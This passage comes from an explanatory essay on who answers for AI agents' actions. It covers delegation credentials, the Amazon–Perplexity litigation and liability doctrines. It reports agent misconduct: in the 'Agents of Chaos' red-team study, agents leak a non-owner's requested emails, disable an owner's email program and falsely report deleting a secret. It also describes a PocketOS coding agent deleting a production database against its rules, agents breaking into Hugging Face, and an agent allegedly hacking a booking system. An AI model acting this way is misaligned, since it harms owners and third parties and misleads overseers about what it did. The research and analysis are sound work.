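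The rule also has to cover people whom agents hire. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can post paid tasks for people. They cite a study of 303 tasks on the site, 99 of which came through channels built for software. Some of the 303 involved impersonating someone or getting around identity checks, though the study looked at one site at one moment, so it can't establish how common such tasks are. It does show that an agent without access to something could pay a person who has it, and limits on the agent's own tools would not prevent this.

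### How software can carry authority

An agent can tell a bank that it is acting for the trading company, but its statement alone doesn't prove this. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that would let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action.

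They build on two protocols that many online services already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a person authorise one service to use their data in another, for instance by allowing an online calendar to read an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. Applied to the accounts department, and with Zhu and Cai's rule for handoffs added, the process would work as follows:

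1. The employee logs in with an identity provider, a service that vouches for people's identities. The provider issues a signed digital record, called a token, that identifies the employee.
2. The employee registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. The employee signs a delegation token that refers to both of the others. It states the agent's scope, when the permission expires and how a service can find out whether the employee has revoked it. The scope might be to read the invoice inbox and, until six o'clock, to pay up to $10,000 to any bank account already in the supplier register.
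4. The agent presents its credentials to the payment service. The service checks the signatures, the expiry time and the scope before it accepts a payment.
5. If the agent passes one payment to a second agent, it passes on a narrower permission, such as paying a named invoice within the hour. It cannot give the second agent power to edit the register, because it never had that power itself.
6. If the employee sees a problem, the employee revokes the delegation token. Services that check for revocation then refuse any further requests that depend on it.

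With this scope, the fraud would have failed even if the agent had believed the email, because the agent could not have sent money to an account outside the register. When ordinary software enforces limits on resources such as files, accounts and tools, those limits hold even if someone has tricked the model. South and colleagues consider this the main advantage of the approach.

Plain-language limits are much weaker. A phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings, and South and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on a language model alone to interpret and enforce it. But formal rules are tedious to write and handle open-ended tasks badly. South and colleagues suggest that a model should translate the user's words into formal permissions, which the user then reviews. If the employee had typed "clear the overdue invoices" into such a system, the draft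 permissions would have either included or excluded the power to change bank details, and the employee would have had to consider that choice before the run began.

South and colleagues warn that reviews can also cause prompt fatigue, in which users who see too many requests start to approve them without reading them. They suggest using fixed rules for common cases and asking a person only about unusual or sensitive ones. The company would still have to decide which cases are sensitive, and it had already overlooked bank details once.

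A signed token shows that the employee granted the permission, but not that the company had given the employee the power to grant it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority against the same organisational records that govern human staff. The check would happen each time another party relies on the authority, and would consider the agent's total spending as well as each transaction. Under the trading company's rule, an agent could make ten payments of $9,400 to the same fraudster without exceeding its limit, but a cap on the total would stop it.

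*Provable Authority* lists several protocols that companies have published for purchases by agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of a transaction. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a standard for checkout by agents, and Visa has one that lets merchants confirm an agent's identity. But in August 2026, Zhu and Cai still described authenticated delegation as early research that few had tested in wide use.

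Public standards are also at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the initiative names agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities for standardisation. These priorities do not specify which credentials a bank should accept.

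### Agents that cannot tell whose instructions count

*Agents of Chaos* also shows why a model should not have to judge for itself who has authority over it. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents using OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and the language models Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent ran with few restrictions on its own isolated virtual machine and had an email account, lasting memory and access to the messaging service Discord. Each had an owner who controlled its settings. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

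The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches and described 11 representative cases. When people other than their owners made requests, the agents complied with most that were not obviously harmful, even when the owner had nothing to gain. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. In another test, the same agent disabled its owner's email program to protect a secret that a non-owner had told it. It then reported that it had deleted the secret, although the message was still in the mailbox.

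Some agents did better. When a researcher impersonated their owner, two agents refused to cooperate. But they confirmed their owner's identity through the same account that the impersonator had described as stolen, a method that would have failed if the story had been true. In another case, one agent warned a second that a person's requests looked suspicious, and the two agreed to be more careful.

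Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the agents' lack of a *stakeholder model*, a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is dealing with, whom its actions might affect and what it owes to each. The agents' standing instructions named an owner, but the model received both those instructions and everybody else's messages as text and could not reliably authenticate either. The agents tended towards "satisfying whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively".

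The study was designed to find examples of failure and does not estimate how often they occur. The software was at an early stage, and the agents had more freedom than a careful company would allow. Newer models may also be better at recognising suspicious requests. However, a false claim to be the owner can be worded exactly like a true one, and no model can then tell them apart by reading more carefully. The evidence has to come from outside the conversation, and the credentials that South and colleagues propose are one way to supply it.

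### Can a valid credential show that someone intended the action?

Credentials solve only part of the problem. If a stranger persuades an agent to forward its owner's emails, the agent does so with the owner's genuine credentials. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone who has none. The request is valid and comes from an authorised agent, so the email service has no basis for refusing it.

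Critics of the delegated-authority view can therefore object that an action may have a perfect-looking record of permission even though nobody wanted it. Zhu and Cai give reasons to take this objection seriously. A request can have the correct form but the wrong meaning, and several permitted steps can add up to something nobody would have permitted as a whole. They argue that a delegation is safe only if the agent interprets the request correctly, the principal has the authority to make it, and each action is permitted under current conditions. The action must then have its expected effect, someone must observe the result and its side effects, and any failure must lead to containment or recovery. Credentials mainly help establish the principal's authority and whether each action is permitted.

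One response is to tie each credential more closely to a particular act. Under Google's protocol, a mandate to buy one item at one price should not work for a different purchase. This narrows the gap between what the user approved and what the agent does, but it might not have saved the $9,400. If the agent had shown the employee a request to pay the right supplier the right amount, the employee might well have signed it without noticing that the account was new, producing a genuine and specific mandate based on a false belief.

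The same thing happens between people, as when a fraudster deceives a finance director into signing a transfer. The director has still authorised the transfer in one sense, but the company would want to know why nobody had checked the account. Supporters of the delegated-authority view should therefore accept that a credential is evidence of authority and sets an outer limit on it. It cannot show that an action within the limit was what the principal wanted. To keep actions in line with what the principal wants, the agent has to interpret the instruction sensibly, and the company has to require confirmation where a misunderstanding would be expensive.

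This concession weakens the idea that better credentials could make every action by an agent legitimate. The case for having credentials still holds, because an agent without a clear scope can misunderstand its instructions just as easily and do far more damage when it does.

### Can a user consent on behalf of others?

A user also cannot consent on behalf of the other people and companies an agent deals with, and no credential can change that. A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity tests how much this limit matters. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account when the customer asks it to.

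On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop using Comet's agents in the Amazon store and complained that Perplexity had refused to operate openly (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity's position was that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

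In March 2026, a district judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by continuing after Amazon's letter, according to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day. The judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way, barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. In her view, Amazon's refusal was decisive, regardless of what the customers had agreed to. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

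On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court decided that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site but do not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The court also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

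The ruling depends on the assistant's limited autonomy. The court observed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Cooley notes that the outcome might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact a website directly. It may be harder to treat an agent's actions as the user's own when the agent makes more of the decisions.

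When Perplexity won, the court was assessing Amazon's likely success under two anti-hacking laws. It left open whether Amazon could sue for breach of contract or on other grounds, so the win does not mean that a customer's consent binds Amazon. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

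Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the store's conditions, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords, and it had declined to remove Amazon from the service.

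Under the contract argument, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning could work against users. If the customer is the one who enters the store, the customer must also follow its rules. A customer whose agreement with Amazon forbids shopping through agents cannot authorize an agent to shop there, just as the accounts employee cannot hand over a power that belongs to the finance director.

The strongest argument on the other side concerns Amazon's motives and size. Jones Day reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon is trying to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's income from advertising and from persuading customers to buy more. If a store's conditions always prevailed, a large company could decide which assistants millions of people may use. The delegated-authority view implies that customers should not give an agent rights they lack themselves. It cannot settle this dispute alone because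 it does not determine which rights customers ought to have against a powerful store.

It would also be unreasonable to require consent from everyone an agent affects. Companies do not ask suppliers for permission before paying them, and most ordinary business would stop if they had to. A more plausible rule is that an agent needs a third party's consent to use something that party owns, such as a private database, an account or a store with conditions of entry. Zhu and Cai argue that other people the agent affects need notice, a way to contest what happened and a remedy. Amazon can block an unwanted agent, but the supplier could not have blocked the payment that went to somebody else and could only ask the company for its money.

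## The view that the people and companies behind an agent always answer for it

On this view, the people or companies behind an agent must deal with any loss it causes, however many steps it took alone. If a trading company's agent misdirects $9,400 owed to a supplier, the supplier has little reason to care how it happened. The company chose to use the agent, connected it to a bank account and profits from the time it saves. A court may find it hard to divide the loss between the company and the developer, but none of it falls on the software.

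Most supporters of this view want courts and regulators to apply existing law, with changes where it fails. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is too different from earlier technology for old rules to work. He argues that AI largely resembles traditional products, and that tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul.

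### Software as a tool

A comment in the American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, the user is in the same legal position as someone whose forklift has damaged a neighbour's wall.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes the stronger, philosophical claim that people project agency onto language models and that accountability rests with the human participants alone. So-called agentic AI would then be human agency exercised indirectly. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making a statement means taking on a commitment that other people can challenge. On this view, when the accounts agent reported that the overdue invoices were clear, it produced a sentence the employee could rely on but made no commitment. Fenoglio thinks greater capability cannot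 give an agent the standing to make commitments, just as beating everyone in a chess club does not make a program a member. In his view, that standing comes from having a position in a human practice.

Fenoglio makes a stronger case that the agent is not responsible than that any particular person is. Even if the agent cannot answer for the payment, it does not follow that the employee or the developer deserves the blame. He also leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the position it now lacks.

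The legal view does not depend on this philosophy. An owner may have to pay if their dog kills a neighbour's chickens, even though the dog has wants of its own.

### The FTC chairman and the hammer

The best-known recent statement of the tool view came from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes his remarks at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Ferguson promised to resist "anthropomorphizing" AI tools for as long as he is chairman, and rejected the idea that agents "break loose" or have "wills and desires of their own". He compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences. He also said that in many of the incidents companies had blamed on a loss of control, the audit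 trails showed that someone had told the agents to do what they did.

The comparison works well when someone orders a hack and gets one, but less well when the instruction was harmless. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that deleted the company's production database in April 2026 while trying to fix a credential problem. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but people had also left a powerful access token within its reach, and the cloud platform did not require a second confirmation. The tool view can handle this case only if people answer for the access they grant and the safeguards they omit, as well as for their instructions.

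Ferguson's record also suggests that he would not always blame a tool's maker for its misuse. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. On Brinsa's reading, Ferguson would hold the provider of a tool with lawful uses liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer meant to use it illegally. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC noted that the original complaint had not alleged such knowledge. A developer whose model is used in thousands of accounts departments could make a similar argument about the invoice fraud.

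As Brinsa points out, the Austin remarks are not law. The FTC went a little further in July 2026, when it said in a proposed policy statement that AI products are not exempt from the ban on deceptive business conduct (Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*). Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under the previous administration and disagrees with Ferguson about much else, has also called for enforcing existing law (Common Dreams, *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*, 2026).

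Existing law has at least one gap, however. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports Senate testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, who agrees that agents are not independent of their creators but doubts that hacking laws cover agents properly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer.

In an Australian case reported in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The man probably wanted only to attend the class. If nobody intended the hack, there may be no one to convict under a law that requires intent. The person who lost the place could still claim compensation, because much of civil law does not require proof that anyone meant harm.

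### Whose payment was it?

Agency law determines when one party's act counts as another's. A court can reach similar results for software by treating it as an instrument through which the trading company acted. Each agency rule affects the $9,400 differently.

The agent's *actual authority* to change the bank details is doubtful. If a human clerk had exceeded the company's instructions, the company might have a claim against the clerk. It has no such claim against its software, so doubt about the agent's authority does not help the company recover the money.

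*Apparent authority* matters more. The company had given the agent working credentials, so the payment service could reasonably treat the request as the company's own. Therefore, the company probably cannot recover the money from the service just because its agent acted on a false email.

Under the same rule, the company still owes the supplier, because the supplier did nothing to suggest that the fraudster could collect its money. That could change if the supplier had carelessly let someone take over its real email account. American courts have sometimes placed such losses on whichever party could best have prevented the fraud.

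A principal *ratifies* an unauthorised act by adopting it afterwards, knowing the important facts. Suppose the agent had also bought a $300 subscription to an invoice-checking service without permission. If the company found out and kept using the service, it would have ratified the purchase and would have to pay. The company did not ratify the fraudulent payment by doing nothing after the employee read that the invoices were clear, because the employee did not know that the bank details had changed.

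The rules are clearest in contract law, where American legislators wrote them long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates an action or responds to one without a person's review. It also allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. Under the federal E-SIGN Act (2000), no one can reject a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as the agents' actions are legally attributable to the party concerned.

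If the accounts agent had agreed with the supplier's software to pay early for a 2% discount, the supplier would probably have to accept $188 less, even if its staff never saw the offer. The 1999 act's drafters had simple programs in mind, but they anticipated in their official comments that electronic agents might one day act autonomously and not just automatically.

The act also lets a person avoid the effects of a mistake, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the other side's electronic agent gave no chance to correct it and the person reports it promptly. The act gives no similar protection to a company whose own electronic agent makes a mistake, which fits the view that companies bear the risks of the tools they choose.

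### Careless staff and defective products

*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the employee had carelessly ignored a warning about the new bank details, the company would be liable. But the employee saw no warning, and software is not an employee. Extending the doctrine to AI agents would therefore be a real change in the law, though a fairly natural one, because a company that would have paid for a clerk's mistake should not escape payment by replacing the clerk with an agent.

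*Negligence* requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that resulted from the failure. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent, or

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. Suppose that phoning a supplier to confirm new bank details costs $5 of staff time, and that one request in 500 is fraudulent. For a $9,400 invoice the expected loss is $18.80, so the company should have required the call. The call would stop being worthwhile only if fewer than about one request in 1,880 were fraudulent.

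The company looks careless under the formula, but the supplier may not need to prove negligence, because it can sue for the debt. Courts also often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss. Negligence matters more if the company tries to recover from the developer. The company could argue that fake bank details are an old and well-known fraud, so a careful developer would have made its accounts agent check them. The developer could reply that the company set no rule about bank details. If a court allowed the claim and found the company 70% at fault, the company would recover 30% of its loss, or $2,820.

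*Product liability* concerns defects in the thing sold. American law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design, from a design defect, where the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it was careful, while a claim about design usually depends on whether a safer design was reasonable. This distinction is hard to apply to AI because developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make it much less useful for developers to argue that they were careful.

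American courts still dispute whether software is a product, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines it as one and explicitly includes AI systems. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A manufacturer can remain liable for defects that arise after the sale if it still controls the product, for instance through updates.

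All of this would help someone whose personal photographs an agent had destroyed, because the directive compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. The directive does not cover a business's missing $9,400, so it would not help with the invoice.

### A chatbot's promise and a hiring tool

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel. When he sued in a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called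 that "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The case is a good example of the principle that companies answer for their AI, and people often cite it as proof, but it is a weak precedent. A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, the chatbot only gave bad advice, and there was just one obvious company to sue.

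*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the company that supplies the software can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, often within minutes. In January 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. In July she let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that they delegated to it their "traditional function" of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview (Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss*). She reasoned that employers should not escape discrimination law by handing hiring to a third party, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss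 Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*.

The agent in this theory is Workday the company, not its software, so a court can apply agency law without deciding whether a program can have duties.

The case is far from a verdict. In June 2026, Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to flag applicants. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case.

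On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that made none of the decisions, and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

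Workday's arguments are mostly about evidence. Even if a vendor can in principle be liable as an agent, each applicant may still have to show that the vendor's software affected the result of their application. The view that people always answer for their tools helps an applicant much less if they cannot prove that anyone used the tool on them.

### The defence that California removed

California has written part of the tool view into law. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

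The law does not make the defendant automatically liable. It expressly allows any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of other people or organisations. The injured person also needs a valid claim, such as negligence or breach of contract.

If someone sued over the invoice in California, neither the trading company nor the developer could defend itself by saying that the agent had changed the bank details on its own. The company could still argue that it had no reason to expect the fraud, or that the developer was mainly at fault. The developer could blame the company's settings, and both could blame the fraudster.

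The forbidden defence may be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. A developer could say that no reasonable person would have predicted the agent's behaviour, which comes close to saying that the agent acted autonomously. Much will depend on how courts describe the harm. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. On that approach, payment to a fraudster is foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the particular email or the agent's 40 steps. If courts required defendants to foresee the steps, the makers of unpredictable agents would have an excuse and AB 316 would achieve little.

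Other states are making related changes. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### Strict liability or negligence?

People who agree that companies must answer for their agents still disagree about when the companies should pay. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm its agent causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it was careless. In the example of the $5 phone call, a company that made every worthwhile check would not be negligent, but a few clever frauds would still get through. Strict liability would make the company pay for those losses, which negligence would leave with the victims.

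Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. American courts have long imposed strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, but they may consider an activity's value to the community, which would explain Calo's condition. He expects that plaintiffs will instead have to show carelessness in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding a system. This is harder while standards of reasonable practice are still developing, but he thinks negligence law can push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

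In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues for strict liability by comparing AI systems to human agents whose principals must pay for their wrongs. She told Axios that frontier labs, which build the most advanced models, are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. Companies that host and deploy the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

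She also thinks courts can often assign liability without understanding a model's inner workings. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the event itself. The same reasoning could apply to an accounts agent that sends money to a new account without any check.

Calo mainly predicts what courts will do, while Lior's 2020 argument concerns what they should do, so the two positions are partly compatible. The dispute is over incentives and fairness. Strict liability spares victims from investigating a company's testing records and gives the company a reason to consider whether it should use an agent for a job at all. But it can also discourage useful work. Herbosch points out that some AI systems greatly benefit people other than their makers and users. A hospital might decide not to use a diagnostic agent if it had to pay for every error the agent made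 but could not charge for all the illness the agent prevented.

The choice of rule hardly matters to the supplier, because the company has to pay the debt under either one. It matters more to strangers, such as the person who lost a place in the fitness class. Strict liability is most attractive in cases like theirs, because they did not choose the agent, have no contract with its user and cannot easily find out how it was tested.

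### Dogs, foxes and wolves

A proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center suggests that different rules could apply to different agents. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes this "canine agentic framework", which Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain modelled on medieval English animal law. That law treated ordinary dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves differently for practical reasons, not because some animals were more wicked than others. The framework sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can be held to account for them.

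| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

AI agents can be compared to animals according to who answers for the harm they do. Some are like Pomeranians, whose owners correct their mistakes and compensate anyone they harm. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips, belongs in this group. Agents like pit bulls need closer regulation, but their owners can still be sued. People largely tolerate agents like foxes, though someone who released a malicious model on purpose, or with extreme carelessness, could still be liable. Agents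 like wolves, which people in medieval England tried to eliminate, are the hardest case because regulators may find nobody to hold responsible under existing laws.

The framework is useful because it treats accountability as something people can lose through the way they build and release a system. It also bears on the dispute over strict liability. Under traditional common law, someone who kept a wild animal was strictly liable for the harm it did, regardless of how careful they had been. A dog's owner was generally strictly liable only after learning that the dog was dangerous. A similar rule for AI would be stricter with companies that knew their agent tended to exceed its instructions.

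A model's category depends on both the model and how people use it. The same model might count as a Pomeranian when it drafts emails and as a pit bull when it controls a bank account.

The wolf category also seems to conflate losing control of an agent with the agent having no owner. Farrar presents the OpenAI agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 as one version of the wolf scenario. Those agents surprised their makers, but everyone knew OpenAI had made them. They look more like pit bulls that escaped. A true wolf would be an agent whose makers could not be identified or no longer existed. For such an agent, the claim that somebody behind it always answers for it may be true morally but of no use in court.

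### When agents from three companies combine

A more ordinary problem arises when there are several owners. Srinivasan argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that current liability rules assume a single agent with a known developer, deployer and user. Newer systems can choose other companies' agents partway through a task, so no person selects the combination that carries it out.

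Suppose that the three agents that read the trading company's email, update its supplier register and send its payments come from companies X, Y and Z, and that X's agent coordinates the work and chose the other two during the run. Each agent does roughly what its maker designed it to do, and together they pay the fraudster. Srinivasan identifies a difficulty with each of three familiar doctrines:

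- The rules on component parts distinguish the maker of a part from the company that assembles the product. Here X's agent did the assembling, and X never specified that it should use parts from Y and Z.
- Vicarious liability needs a principal who authorised the agent's actions. The trading company may not even know that the agents from Y and Z took part.
- Joint fault requires a court to work out what each party contributed. Without records of what passed between the agents at each handoff, the injured party may be unable to prove it.

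Srinivasan adds that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence of AI autonomy. This part of the objection seems too strong, because the statute covers any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm. X, Y and Z could therefore all lose the defence at once, though how much each should pay remains unresolved.

One reply is that the supplier does not need to work out which agent failed, because the trading company owes the money regardless and can argue with X, Y and Z afterwards. This reply works whenever the victim has a contract with a deployer that can afford to pay. It is weaker when the victim has no such contract, or when the deployer is a sole trader with no savings.

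Courts also have some experience with harms that several parties may have caused. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The injured man could not prove who had fired the pellet, so the court required each of the other two to prove that he had not. Herbosch finds another precedent in medical malpractice, where courts have long dealt with uncertainty about whether treatment would have changed a patient's recovery. The EU's directive makes companies jointly liable when more than one is liable for the same damage.

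These precedents only partly answer the objection. Both hunters were careless, but X, Y and Z may each have built a reasonable agent that failed only in combination with the others. A court that applied negligence law strictly could find that none of the companies was careless. The directive still requires each company to be liable before they can share the liability.

Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose a rule in advance. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the whole sum from any liable company, and the companies would divide it among themselves. Under proportional fault, each would pay only its own share. If Z were 40% at fault for a $9,400 loss and went bankrupt, the victim would lose $3,760. A third option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. This would give the victim an obvious company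 to sue and X a reason to be careful about which agents its own agent can call. But it could be unfair to X if the trading company had insisted on connecting an unreliable payment agent.

Any of these rules would probably be better than making each victim sue to find the answer. They would still leave a dispute about the liability of the companies that make the underlying models, which may be several contracts away from the person harmed. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2 December 2026), Rossini argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. If deployers bear most of the losses, the developers best able to fix a recurring fault may have too little reason to do so. Deployers can reduce that problem by letting their agents call only services whose providers have agreed in advance to share the losses those services cause.

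## The view that some harms leave nobody fairly responsible

A court can make a company pay for its AI agent's mistake without deciding that anyone there deserves blame. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps can accept this, because their main concern is blame. They argue that an agent can do serious harm by taking an action that no person foresaw or could have prevented. The victims reasonably want to know whose fault it was, but on this view blaming anyone would be unfair.

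The view concerns people who took proper care, so it does not excuse careless companies. It implies that these people will be connected to more harms as machines take over more decisions.

### Why learning machines might leave a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the widely shared view that it is fair to hold people responsible for what they do only if they have control over it. Having control means that they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have a real choice between actions.

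With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so the user can predict the results and becomes responsible for them. Matthias gives the example of a candle, which everyone knows how to use without reading instructions. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

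Some losses are nobody's fault, even when no learning machine is involved. A technician on Earth may steer a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute delay in the radio signal. Society treats such a loss as an accident and shares the cost.

Matthias argues that harms for which nobody is fairly responsible become common when machines learn while they work. Suppose the lifts in an office tower adjust to traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer chose a sound learning method, but by then the lifts' behaviour depended on what they had learned in that building. The engineers could not have designed the errors out, because the system learns by making them. Matthias also argues that a good average record does not help, because even if 97% of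 lifts run close to their best, nobody can tell from that figure what one lift will do on a given morning.

He did not think society could stop using such machines, because they do jobs that simpler programs cannot. He concluded that moral practice and the law would have to deal with the gap.

The argument needs some adjustment for today's agents, because the model inside an accounts agent usually does not keep learning from each invoice. Its developer can therefore test the same model that the customer will use, but tests show only how it behaves in the cases the testers thought of. Nobody can read the model's knowledge like a list of rules, as Matthias noted of much smaller neural networks. He also observed that the programmer of an adaptive machine hands part of the control to the machine's surroundings. An agent that reads email is open to this kind of influence whether or not it learns,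 because a stranger's message can change what it does next.

Responsibility depends largely on how specifically a person has to foresee the harm. People hold drunk drivers responsible even though no drunk driver knows which pedestrian the car will hit. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, as it usually is in negligence law, the manufacturer could foresee that the lifts would sometimes strand somebody. Matthias allows in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if it had not properly warned buyers of the dangers. The argument for a responsibility gap is strongest when the risk was worth taking, everyone handled it properly and the harm happened anyway.

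### A robot that bombs surrendering soldiers

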